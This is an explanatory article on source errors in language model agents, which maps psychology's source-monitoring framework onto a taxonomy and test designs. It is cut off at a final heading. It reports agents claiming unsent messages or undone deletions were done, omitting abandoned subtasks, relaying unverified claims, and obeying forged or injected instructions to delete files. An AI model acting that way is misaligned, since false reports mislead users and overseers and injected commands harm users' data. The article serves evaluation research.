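# Source errors in language model agents: a taxonomy for evaluation

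## How people judge the source of a memory, and what an agent has to go on

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, a system trained to continue text, to carry out tasks such as searching the web, running commands, editing files and sending messages. The text it works from comes from the user, the company that operates the agent, web pages and other programs, and a good deal comes from the agent's own earlier output. A source error, or provenance error, is a wrong judgment about which of these sources a piece of content came from, whether or not the content is true.

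Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a trip from Vienna to Venice. The agent opens a travel blog whose writer mentions that she never takes night trains because she can't sleep on them. At the end of the session, the agent's software saves a few notes for future use, including "Doesn't take night trains." A month later, the same user asks for the cheapest way to Rome, which is a night train. The agent leaves it out and, when the user asks why, says the user had ruled night trains out. The agent has attributed the blogger's preference to the user, even though the note recorded that preference correctly and nobody attacked the agent or lied to it.

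People make mistakes like this too, and psychologists have studied them for more than forty years.

### A memory without a label

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of reality monitoring, their term for how people distinguish memories of things that happened from memories of things they only thought or imagined. The theory also covers why people sometimes fail to do this. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out a more general framework that also covers other judgments about a memory's origin, such as who said something or whether one read it or heard it. They called the processes behind all these judgments source monitoring.

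The framework's main claim is that a memory typically has no tag that gives its source. Instead, according to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, a person recalls some features of the original event and attributes the experience to a source based on them. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, sort these features into four groups: details of place and time, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotional tone, and traces of one's own mental work, which psychologists call cognitive operations. Someone who recalls a news story as a voice with no picture will probably conclude that it came from the radio.

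Memories of things seen or heard tend to have more sensory detail and a fuller setting than memories of things imagined, which tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2022 review of ways to judge whether a statement is true, gives the example of thinking that one must have had a coat on because the night was so cold. These are average differences, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. No single cue is enough to identify the source, so a person has to compare what comes to mind with what memories from each source are usually like.

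People usually judge the source of a memory quickly and without noticing. They can also do it slowly, by drawing on other things they know. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then doubts the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town at the time. External evidence can also serve as a check, as when a train ticket supports a shaky memory of a journey. People are more likely to make the slow check when a mistake would have consequences for them.

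Some source judgments hardly draw on memory of the event. *Source memory for advertisements* (2020) describes people who decide that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This is a reasonable way to guess, but it gives the wrong answer when a statement is atypical of its source.

Johnson and Mitchell treat right and wrong attributions as products of the same mechanisms, so a source error doesn't require a special malfunction. Errors are more likely when the sources resemble each other, when the person is distracted during the event or at recall, when time is short, or when the person accepts weak evidence. Some of the experiments they describe are older than the framework. In one from 1973, people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and many later remembered hearing that he broke it. They had inferred this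 themselves and attributed it to the speaker. In another, people who had waited briefly in an office tended to remember books that had not been there and to forget a skull that had. Much the same account covers the misinformation effect, in which details from later questioning enter a witness's memory of the event; unconscious plagiarism, in which a person mistakes someone else's idea for their own; and source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from.

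### Three comparisons

*Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017) divides source judgments into three comparisons, according to what a person has to tell apart.

Reality monitoring means deciding whether a memory came from an internal or an external source, such as whether a person said a sentence or heard someone else say it, or whether they dreamed an event or witnessed it.

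External source monitoring means telling one outside source from another, such as judging whether a picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, or which of two colleagues shared some news.

Internal source monitoring means telling apart two things that both came from oneself. A laboratory example is whether one said a sentence aloud or only in one's head, and an everyday example is whether one took a pill this morning or only thought about taking it. Actions count as internal here because they originate with the person who does them. Garrison, Bond and colleagues cite a study that asked patients with paralysis on one side of the body whether they had earlier performed an action or only imagined it. Patients who were unaware of their paralysis did worse than those who knew about it.

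A common test of reality monitoring uses familiar word pairs. The participant gets some pairs complete ("Laurel and Hardy") and others with the second word missing, to fill in mentally. Later the participant gets only the first word and has to say whether the second word had been present, whether they had supplied it, or whether the pair is new. Garrison, Bond and colleagues ran a version in which 45 adults read or heard the pairs, then spoke each completed pair aloud or thought it silently. The researchers expected more confusion with heard pairs, because a word supplied in inner speech is more like a heard word than a printed one, and the results matched their prediction. Speaking the pairs aloud made participants more accurate about the source than thinking them silently.

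Participants also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse, as many earlier studies of healthy adults had found. There are at least two possible explanations, both concerning the standard of evidence people apply. People may need only a little sensory detail to conclude that something came from outside. Or they may assume that they would remember producing something themselves, and so attribute anything without such a memory to someone else. The second assumption is unreliable for anyone who produces a lot of words and keeps few records of producing them.

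The source of an item can also have more than one aspect. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues had either the participant or the experimenter read each word pair aloud, then asked in separate blocks who had spoken and whether the second word had been visible or imagined. The 47 participants were clearly better at remembering who had spoken. So a person may know one aspect of an item's source but not another.

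### Remembering the thing and remembering its source

All of this assumes a distinction between item memory and source memory. Item memory is memory of whether one has encountered something before, such as a word in an experiment. Source memory is memory of where, when or how one encountered it. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (2021) illustrates the difference with a person who remembers enjoying a dish and needs to remember the restaurant to eat it again. Source tasks are generally harder than item tasks.

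Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, give the framework's reason for this. A vague, undifferentiated sense of a past event can be enough to recognise an item as old, but choosing between source A and source B takes more complete information. Timing experiments support this. When participants had to answer after set delays, some very short, they could tell old items from new ones before they could tell imagined items from perceived ones. Later analysts questioned whether those data were conclusive, but a follow-up with more delays found the same order. Tanyas and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether the search for the source begins only after the item search has succeeded or runs partly alongside it.

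The two kinds of memory also respond differently to the same conditions. In the word-pair study by Garrison, Bond and colleagues, whether people heard or read the pairs made no reliable overall difference to recognition, but it did affect how accurately they identified the source. A test of recognition alone would have missed this effect. The agent in the travel example would also pass such a test, since it reproduced the remark about night trains without error.

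### What the model receives

Unlike a person's memories, an agent's input contains labels. To see how far they help, we have to consider the model separately from the software around it.

The model is a fixed mathematical function. Training sets its weights, the very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use does not change them. On each call, the model receives a sequence of tokens (whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word) and produces more tokens. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memories.

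*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the harness of Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the result to the model. The model returns either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is text in a set format that requests an action, such as running a command. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the previous input, and sends the whole thing back to the model. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of rounds, until the model returns a reply instead of another tool call.

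Codex makes each of these requests self-contained. An agent appears to remember what the user said ten minutes ago because the harness has sent the words again. The input and output must together fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the accumulated material with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction.

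Role tags mark which part of this stream belongs to whom. OpenAI has published harmony, the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a special marker and the name of a role, followed by a second marker, the content and a closing marker. The published example has a system message with the date and some settings, a developer message that tells the model to answer in riddles and lists two tools, and a user message that asks about the weather in San Francisco. It ends with an opening marker and the role "assistant", and the model continues from there. The format also divides the model's own output into separate channels for its reasoning, the text around its tool calls and its final answer.

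So the labels exist. What they record is a different matter. Bolin's description makes it possible to set the label of each item in a Codex conversation beside its actual origin:

| Content | Where it comes from | Label in the input |
|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI's server | system |
| Rules on file and network access | Templates in the harness | developer |
| Optional extra instructions | The user's configuration file | developer |
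| "User instructions" | Several sources, which the harness combines | user |
| Current folder and command shell | The harness | user |
| The request | The person at the keyboard | user |
| Reasoning | The model | reasoning |
| Tool call | The model | function call |
| Tool output | The program that the harness ran | function call output |
| Reply | The model | assistant |

Three things arrive here under the label "user", but the person typed only one of them during the conversation. If the current folder changes partway through, the harness inserts another "user" message to report the change. Conversely, text from the user's own configuration file arrives as a "developer" message, which ranks above anything the user types.

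By design, a role in OpenAI's scheme mainly marks authority and only roughly marks origin. It indicates how much weight the content should have, in the order system, developer, user, assistant. OpenAI's 2024 specification for its models, which DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec* reproduces, defined "user" as input from end users or as a catch-all for data that the model should have. It also stated that the application always sets the role, while the model generates the content of its own messages. A role tag is therefore good evidence of which role the harness assigned to a text, but whether that role matches the text's author depends on the harness.

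A tag also covers a whole message, even when the message contains text from several sources. One tool result may be a web page with an article, a quotation inside the article, an advertisement and forty readers' comments, all under one label. The model can tell these apart only by their wording and layout, roughly as a person judges the source of a memory by its features.

A role tag is itself just a few tokens in the same stream as the text it marks. It has an effect because the model saw the format in training and learned to respond to it; OpenAI warns that the gpt-oss models do not work correctly without the harmony format. Nothing inside the model enforces the tag the way an operating system stops one user from opening another's files. Only experiments can show how reliably a given model uses the tags, and how far it relies on style and plausibility instead.

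An agent has better evidence than people do for one of the three comparisons, whether an action was carried out or only planned. When Codex carries out a tool call, the call and its output both go into the input with the same identifier. An action that the model only planned leaves no such pair. A pill box with a compartment for each day gives people a similar record of whether they took a pill. The agent's input also contains weaker evidence. A turn in Codex ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", which goes back into the input on the next turn. That message is the model's statement about what happened, and it would look the same if the file did not exist.

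### Text that arrives with less

An agent also draws on what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights without a source tag. A model can state the boiling point of ethanol with nothing in its input to show where the figure came from. This is the closest an agent comes to the human case in the framework, though a person may at least remember the classroom or page where they learned the fact.

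Retrieved documents are passages that the harness or a search tool picks from a larger collection and adds to the input. Depending on how the harness was built, they may come with a title and a date, or several may be run together in one block.

A memory store is a file or database outside the model that lasts from one session to the next. In a typical design, a model reads a finished conversation and writes a few short facts, a step called consolidation, and the harness saves them. In later sessions, the harness looks up the facts that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model cannot see the original conversation unless the harness kept it and provides a way to search it. Without that access, the model cannot recover the source of a fact that was saved without one.

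In the night train example, the blogger's remark entered the first session as correctly labelled tool output, in a page whose "I" was plainly the blogger. The consolidation step then reduced the page and the conversation to a few notes, and the one about night trains had no subject and no source. A month later the harness placed that note in the input, most likely among other notes that did describe the user. The available cues were the note's position, its form, and the plausibility of a traveller having such a preference, and all of them pointed to the user. A slow check would have needed the old transcript. The wrong answer appeared in the last session, but the mistake was made in the first, when the note left out the blogger. A test that examined only the model's final answer would therefore put the fault in the wrong place.

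## The kinds of source error an agent can make

The three comparisons that psychologists use depend on a single distinction between what came from inside a person and what came from outside. An agent has to distinguish more kinds of source. Its external sources are the user, the operator (the company that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions), tools and documents, and often other agents that do part of the work. Its internal sources are its earlier output, the reasoning it wrote before that output, and what its weights retain from training. The agent can confuse any two of these seven kinds of source, or two sources of the same kind, such as two documents.

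The table has the true source in the rows and the credited source in the columns.

| True source | User | Operator | Tool or document | Other agent | Own output | Own reasoning | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User** | role, if the wrong person | role | role | role | other-to-self | other-to-self | – |
| **Operator** | role | correct | role | role | other-to-self | other-to-self | – |
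| **Tool or document** | role | role | document, if the wrong one | role | other-to-self | other-to-self | – |
| **Other agent** | role | role | role | role, if the wrong agent | other-to-self | other-to-self | – |
| **Own output** | self-to-other | self-to-other | self-to-other | self-to-other | planned-as-done, if the agent only described the action | – | – |
| **Own reasoning** | self-to-other | self-to-other | self-to-other | self-to-other | planned-as-done | correct | – |
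| **Training** | self-to-other | self-to-other | document | self-to-other | – | – | correct |

"Own output" includes the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. Crediting a fact from training to the user counts as self-to-other, because a model can bring up such a fact only by writing it. A dash marks a mix-up that can happen but has no name here. Most dashes are in the training column, where the agent presents something it read on one web page as general knowledge. Another dash marks the reverse of a planned-as-done error, as when the agent makes a payment, later treats it as one it only considered, and pays twice.

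Source loss has no cell in the table, because the agent doesn't credit the content to anyone when it happens. Instead, the agent loses the record of the actual source (the row). In a later session, it has to choose a source to credit (the column) without that record, and can make almost any of the other errors.

### One booking, six mistakes

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The agent can read the user's email, search for fares, make bookings and send messages, and it keeps notes from earlier sessions. One note reads "Must be home by Friday evening." The note comes from a colleague's email about a different trip, but the consolidation step omitted any mention of the colleague. The agent therefore looks only at Friday flights, which cost more.

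In its first message, the agent suggests a budget of 900 euros. The user answers a question about seats and doesn't mention money. An hour later, the agent rejects a better flight because it exceeds "your 900-euro limit".

The mailbox also contains an itinerary from a travel agency, with the sentence "I have compared all the fares and this is the lowest." The agent mistakes this for the result of its own search and does not compare the fares.

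Two hotels have sent offers, and only one allows free cancellation. The agent books the other hotel and tells the user that that hotel's offer includes free cancellation. The booked hotel also asks in its email for the reader to add an airport transfer. The agent adds it and lists it among the user's requests.

The last step in the agent's plan is to message the organisers about a late arrival. The agent never sends the message, but it tells the user in its closing report that the organisers know.

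### The six kinds

In a self-to-other error, the agent credits its own output to the user, a tool or the world. The 900-euro limit is an example. The human counterpart is a reality-monitoring error in which a person judges an imagined item to be a perceived one. These errors are harmful because the agent then treats a guess as an instruction or a measurement. An agent that writes "go ahead and delete it" and then credits the user takes its own words as the user's permission. The agent can also credit a tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents that assert values their tools never returned.

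In an other-to-self error, the agent mistakes outside text for its own output or reasoning, as it did with the travel agency's sentence. The human equivalent is unconscious plagiarism. An agent has little reason to repeat a check it appears to have done already, so the outside claim goes unchecked. Anyone who can write in the agent's voice can exploit this.

Experiments on people suggest testing agents both for claiming others' actions as their own and for attributing their own actions to others, since which error is more common evidently depends on the task. Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, had pairs take turns forming letters and shapes with their bodies. A day later, participants who tried to repeat their own poses produced about 24 correct ones on average, along with 8 of their partner's. Others tried to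 repeat their partner's poses and produced about 16 correct ones, along with 8 of their own. Some of these errors could be guesses that matched by chance, since there are only so many ways to form an X with the body. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, found the two errors equally common in an online experiment with simple drag-and-drop actions. In an earlier study that Lange and colleagues describe, people credited their own ideas to their partner about twice as often as they claimed their partner's.

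In a planned-as-done error, the agent treats an action it only planned or described as one it carried out, as with the message to the organisers. This is a failure of internal source monitoring, like believing one has taken a pill after only thinking about taking it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for grading agents' runs, includes a pattern that would often precede this error, in which an agent writes and refines the text of a task but never makes the tool call. The user is left with an unfinished job and a report that it is done, which discourages anyone from finishing it.

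The airport transfer is a role error, in which the agent credits outside text to the wrong role. The human counterpart is a failure of external source monitoring. The harm increases with the authority of the credited role, and is greatest when the agent treats a stranger's text as coming from the user or operator. The agent can also confuse two people in the same role. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants in group settings, reports that a voice assistant can mistake a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for its main user. That person's words can then change a request in progress or open access to the user's information.

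In a document error, the agent credits a fact to the wrong document, or credits a document with a fact that came from training. The cancellation terms are an example of the first, which is also an error of external source monitoring. The second is closer to the experiment in which people remembered books in an office that had none, crediting their own expectations to the room. In both cases, a user who relies on the citation may act on terms that don't apply, and one who checks it will look in the wrong place.

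Source loss occurs when a memory store keeps content but drops the record of where it came from. The note about Friday is one example, and the equivalent in humans is source amnesia. In the sleeper effect, a related finding in humans, content from a distrusted source continues to influence people after they have forgotten the source. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) applies both ideas to agents that keep memories and take part in online communities. A warning such as "this is from an anonymous post" protects an agent only while it stays attached to the claim.

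An agent can drop the source of a claim or name the wrong one, and the two errors can look alike in a finished text. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for grading dialogue summaries, separates them. It has one error for swapping the speakers and another, "viewpoint distortion", for stating what a speaker said as plain fact. If Ana says the museum is closed on Mondays, "Ben says it is closed" is the first error and "It is closed" is the second. The second sentence may well be true, but the reader can no longer tell who said it.

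### What does not count as a source error

Whether a statement is true and where it came from are separate questions. The agent made a source error when it mistook the travel agency's comparison for its own, even if the agency's fare really was the lowest and a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong. If a railway's website gives the wrong departure time and the agent repeats it, correctly naming the website, the agent has not made a source error.

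If an agent states a source error, the statement is false about the source, as in "You set a limit of 900 euros" when the user didn't set it. Often the agent states nothing and just acts on the error, for example by not running a search.

Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, makes the same distinction based on experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent. Claude Code had written instructions to itself and then insisted that they came from the user. Some readers replied that nobody should give an agent so much access to live systems. Dwyer considers that a different problem, which seems right, because tighter permissions limit the damage from a wrong attribution but don't explain why the agent made it.

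An agent can also identify the source correctly but give it too much authority. It might book the airport transfer even though it can correctly report that the hotel requested it. Clearer source labels would not help, because the agent already has that information. It needs a better rule about whose requests to follow. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A model could do that even if it attributed each claim to the right subagent. In prompt injection, an agent treats outside text as an instruction with authority the text does not have, either because it mistakes the source or because it trusts the source too much.

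Deliberate misreporting is harder to separate from source errors because both can produce the same report. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, describes a Gmail cleanup in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The model may have mistaken its plan for a completed action, which would be a planned-as-done error. It may also have written the usual ending for a cleanup task without checking the record, or reported success even though it correctly represented the failure.

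*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. False reports are therefore common among agents' failures, but the figure doesn't separate source errors from other false reports.

Some reports mislead by omission, even though they attribute nothing to the wrong source. In another *AgentDecept* case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify playlist as requested but abandoned the requested removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions, which it described accurately and attributed to the right source.

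### How far the comparison with people goes

The psychologists' framework assumes that a memory carries no tag naming its source, so it fits an agent best where the agent's text has no dependable tag either, as with facts from training and notes saved without a subject. In those cases, the conditions that mislead people, such as similar sources, would probably mislead the model too. Even role tags may act as one cue among several. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that tags, writing style and explicit declarations of a role all activate the same internal representation in the four models it examined.

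The analogy with human memory weakens when the agent can look the source up. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models a version of a test that psychologists use on people. In its first experiment, every model correctly identified all the words it had supplied. The paper attributes this to retrieval, because the words were still in the context window when the models were asked about them. People would also do well on such a test if they could consult the study list, and we would learn little about their memory from the results. The models did make mistakes with words the experimenters had supplied, but many of these began when a model misread the item.

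An agent's memory can include a record of its source, which human memory typically lacks. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes WikiTrace, a memory system in which every stored lesson includes the identifier of the run it came from. The complete runs remain available as read-only files. The agent is prompted to go back to the original run when a lesson lacks the details needed to act on it, comes from a failed run or contradicts another lesson. A person who doubts a memory can look for evidence, such as a train ticket, but cannot re-examine the original experience. The remaining risk is that the identifier is wrong or that the agent never follows it.

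A wrong label can also cause the error. Dwyer first suspected that the Claude Code harness was marking the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, the model read its input correctly, but the agent as a whole still credited the wrong source. Dwyer later added that people had reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, often as a conversation approached the limit of the context window, which makes it less likely that a single harness bug explains all the cases. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can fix a harness bug quickly, while a model that misreads correct tags may need new training.

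Human research is therefore most useful for its categories and experimental designs. It is a much weaker basis for predicting how often an agent will err, or in which direction, because results for people vary with the task and an agent's access to an exact transcript depends on its harness.

### Other ways to sort the same failures

Most taxonomies of agent failure sort by where in the process an error enters. A prominent one is by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*. They collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, of which 443 contained a hallucination. Their taxonomy has five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use) and 14 subcategories. The aim is to find the step responsible for a wrong final answer, which they define as

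$$t^* = \min\{\,t : y(\tau) \neq y^{gt} \ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{gt}\,\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $y(\tau)$ is its answer, $y^{gt}$ is the correct answer, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with step $t$ corrected and everything after it redone. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the correct answer.

This definition is sensible for debugging, but it leaves out any source error that ends in a correct answer. The categories also hide what source errors have in common. In the Lisbon trip, the invented budget would probably count as a planning hallucination, under "introduce nonexistent or misleading facts". The unsent message and the skipped fare comparison would both be missed tool calls, although the first is planned-as-done and the second is other-to-self. The human-interaction category covers incorrect messages from the user, so an annotator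 who made the same role error as the agent could put the hotel's request about the airport transfer there and blame the user.

Even good models of 2025 had difficulty finding the responsible step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 41.1%, and five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on tool-use hallucinations. Liu and colleagues had removed the runs on which four model judges all agreed, so these are scores on hard cases. They are still a reason for caution about asking one model to read another's transcript and explain what went wrong.

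Taxonomies of memory failure similarly lack a category for source errors. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, defines "memorization hallucinations" as cases in which an agent relies on stored content without checking that it is correct. The content may be outdated, fabricated or a blend of several memories. This definition doesn't cover "Must be home by Friday evening", which was an accurate record of what somebody wrote. *MemTrace* (2026) distinguishes seven errors in the testing and operation of memory systems, ranging from a faulty reference answer to information that the system overwrote, deleted, or failed to store or retrieve. None of the seven is a wrong source, and the note about Friday would qualify as an extraction error only if the colleague's identity counted as part of the critical information.

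Research on provenance comes closer to the subject. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on recording what happens during an agent's run. It represents a run as a graph in which some nodes are pieces of content, such as a document or a tool's output, and others are events, such as a tool call. Nine kinds of link connect the nodes. Three record whether content supports, contradicts or invalidates something else, and one records that content was reworked from earlier content. Two record what caused or shaped a step, and the last three record which content a step used, produced or updated.

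The graph keeps influence separate from justification. A false note in memory can cause a booking without justifying it. Wang and colleagues also record whether the harness logged each link as it happened, someone inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. They regard declared links as the weakest and count a model's written reasoning as a declaration, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

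Such a graph records where content came from, but not whether the model can tell where it came from. Still, many source errors are declared links that contradict logged ones, so comparing the two can reveal them. For example, the agent declares that the user set the limit, but the log contains the number only in the agent's own message. This comparison works only for errors that the agent puts into words. When the agent silently skips a fare search, it makes no declaration to compare, so someone has to ask it or infer the mistake from its behaviour.

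### Separate lines of work, and no common benchmark

These six kinds of error were identified in separate lines of research. The categories of self-to-other and other-to-self errors come from psychological research on reality monitoring, which researchers have begun to apply to models. The category of role errors comes mainly from research on prompt injection, and that of document errors from research on citations. Evidence on planned-as-done errors comes from studies of how truthfully agents report their work, and evidence on source loss comes from studies of memory systems. All six fit the same definition, but it is unknown whether they share a cause inside the model, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

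The idea of applying source monitoring to these systems is a few years old. In *Memory Traces*, Chauvet (2024) asked whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, are "Tulving Machines", or systems that fit the psychologist Endel Tulving's theory of memory. Chauvet gave a small Mistral model sixteen words to remember, each with a related word or a rhyme, and later cued it with new related words and new rhymes. For words learned with a related word, the model recalled 49% from a related cue and 11% from a rhyme. People in a 1975 experiment recalled 52% and 45%. Many of the model's wrong answers were words that had not been on the list but were strongly associated with the cue.

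Chauvet took this as a sign that the model had little or no ability to identify the source of remembered information. The intrusions resemble a document error, with words from training in place of words from the list, but Chauvet never asked the model where a word came from. The low scores with rhymes may also have occurred simply because rhymes were poor cues for this model, which had failed to produce correct ones when Chauvet was preparing the materials. The paper documents an early version of the idea better than it demonstrates a deficit in models.

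Existing benchmarks each cover part of the taxonomy. *Tokengeist* (2026) introduces 685 conversations with 3,970 marked passages, each with a correct provenance graph. Its method recovered 82–94% of the original sources, against 11–38% for methods that process the whole transcript in one pass. The benchmark tests how well an outside tool can trace an answer, not whether the model can name its sources. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on conflicting memories and penalises claims credited to the wrong source, but only as one level in one part of its grading scale.

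*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) provides part of a test for planned-as-done errors. Its 224 tasks run in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and the score depends on how the data changed between the start and the end, so an unsent message would show up. The test would also need to compare those changes with the agent's own account, since an agent that admits it didn't send the message has failed the task without making a source error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* makes the same criticism of ordinary tool benchmarks, which give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score whenever both lead to a wrong answer.

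No single benchmark appears to cover all six kinds of source error. In a related result on provenance, Wang and colleagues rated the benchmarks in their survey and found none that evaluates the complete chain from sources to final output. They may have missed one, because they collected their 71 works by following citations from fifteen starting points and had no second independent rater. Even with a benchmark of the complete chain, evaluators would also need to ask the agent at each step where its information came from.

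## How to test for source errors and score them

One basic design can test for all six kinds of source error. The tester gives the agent a history in which every piece of content has a known source, adds unrelated work, and then checks whether the agent still treats each piece according to its source. Other explanations for the results are hard to rule out. An agent can name the right source by common sense, or name the wrong one because it misread the item or answers "the user" whenever it is unsure.

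### Building the history

The items are the pieces of content whose source the agent must identify. Each should be equally plausible from every source in the test. If the agent is organising a staff dinner, "Somewhere near the station" could come from the user, the agent or a colleague's email. "I'm allergic to shellfish" would be unsuitable because the agent could rule itself out from the content alone, without keeping track of the source.

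The tester then assigns each item a source at random, and does so again for every run. Over many runs, each item appears under every source, so differences in content can't explain differences in the results. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, used this design with 101 people. They chose 84 trivia statements that most readers would be unsure about and showed each one in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites, paired at random for each participant. Three of the sites carried content written by AI and the other three by people.

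Items from the agent itself take more work, because a tester can't dictate what a model writes. If the model makes its own suggestions, they will differ from the user's in content and style. The tester can avoid this by collecting the model's suggestions in advance and, in new runs, placing each one at random in either the user's messages or the agent's earlier replies. The model has no memory of writing them, so its only evidence of their source is the text and tags in its new input. However, an inserted reply lacks the reasoning that would normally come before it, which could reveal the item's source.

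In experiments on people, a delay weakens the memory, but a model with fixed weights is affected only by what happens to the text during the delay. A tester can check the agent after several thousand words of unrelated work, with the items still in the context window; after compaction, when a summary has replaced the items; or in a new session, when only stored notes remain. Each condition needs its own score. If the agent fails only in the new session, the notes may be at fault, so the tester should inspect the stored notes after each write. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for planted memories, does this.

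The test also needs new items, which resemble the others but never appeared. Metzger and colleagues used 42 of them. An agent that attributes many new items to the user is accepting whatever sounds plausible, so its correct answers on the old items should count for less.

The table adapts the design to each kind of error, using the trip to Lisbon.

| Kind | What the history contains | Question | Action that suggests the error |
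|---|---|---|---|
| Self-to-other | A budget that only the agent proposed | Who set the budget? | Rejects a better flight that exceeds it |
| Other-to-self | A travel agency's statement that it compared fares | Who compared the fares? | Skips its own comparison |
| Planned-as-done | A message in the plan, but no tool call that sends it | Has the message gone out? | Finishes without sending it |
| Role | A hotel's request to add a transfer | Who asked for the transfer? | Books it without checking with the user |
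| Document | Two hotel offers, one with free cancellation | Which offer includes it? | Books the other hotel for its flexibility |
| Source loss | A colleague's deadline, saved as a note | Whose deadline is it? | Applies it to the user in a later session |

Each row needs a matching version where the same action would be right, such as a run in which the user did set the budget. Otherwise, an agent that always rejects expensive flights would appear to make a source error.

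### Three readings

The most direct test is to ask the agent who said something and give it fixed answers to choose from: the user, the agent, the email, or nobody. But the question also reminds the agent to think about sources, which can change what it does next. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gave ten models a forged notice that claimed authority and called for files to be deleted. In one set of runs, GPT-5.5 tried to delete the files in all 150 trials. When the prompt told it to analyse the notice for signs of forgery first, it never tried to delete them.

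To keep the question from disturbing the agent's work, evaluators can copy the history at the point of the test, ask the question in one copy, and continue the ordinary task in the other. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, similarly collected a model's reports and actions in separate calls. Evaluators can also use attributions that the agent makes unprompted. *XYEval* (2026) gave coding agents misleading suggestions from users, then had model judges mark whether each agent's working text presented a suggestion as the user's idea or the agent's own. This method doesn't disturb the agent, but it covers only the sources that the agent mentions.

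Behaviour can reveal source errors when the right action depends on the source. If the user set a limit of 900 euros, the agent should respect it or ask. If the agent proposed the limit itself, it can drop the limit when a much better flight costs 940 euros. If an agent rejects that flight in 80% of runs when the user set the limit and in 75% when the agent proposed it, the source has hardly affected its choice, whatever the agent says about the source when asked.

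Requests and factual claims need separate tests. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent could ignore a document's attempt to override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task. For example, a hotel's email might ask the agent to book an airport transfer and also state that no trains run at night. An agent that refuses to book the transfer but never looks up the trains passes the test for requests and fails the one for factual claims.

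The tester should decide in advance which actions count. Leong scored 14,294 trials from 29 model endpoints in three ways. Under the rule fixed before the trials, which required the delete call to name the protected folder's path, the average rate was 1.21%. It rose to 12.9% when deletions of a parent folder also counted, and to 20.2% when any delete call did. Counting the parent folder seems reasonable, since deleting it would destroy the protected one too. But Leong chose that rule after seeing the data, and when the choice of rule can change the rate tenfold, a tester could easily pick one that gives a convenient result.

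If a model's weights are public, the tester can also examine its internal state, usually with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the source of a text from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. Probes easily reach high accuracy, but the result is easy to misinterpret. Leong's probes identified the source format with 97.5–100% accuracy in four models. They did nearly as well at the earliest layer, before the network had done much with the text, so much of the signal was formatting.

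Leong then ran a stricter test on two models, with the role tag, quotation marks, position and instruction held constant or balanced. The probes still separated user text from retrieved text almost perfectly, but they also separated two phrasings from the same source, "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order". They did no better than chance when the grammatical framing changed. The probes had evidently learned the wording of the attribution. The result was uninterpretable under the rules fixed in advance, so it doesn't show that the models lack a more general representation of source.

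A better probe is trained on identical text placed in different role tags, as in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) repeats that method on a Qwen and a Gemma model. It also compares attacks with harmless text in the same template, so the template can't distinguish them. Any such probe should also be put through Leong's two checks, the earliest layer and synonyms.

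### When the readings disagree

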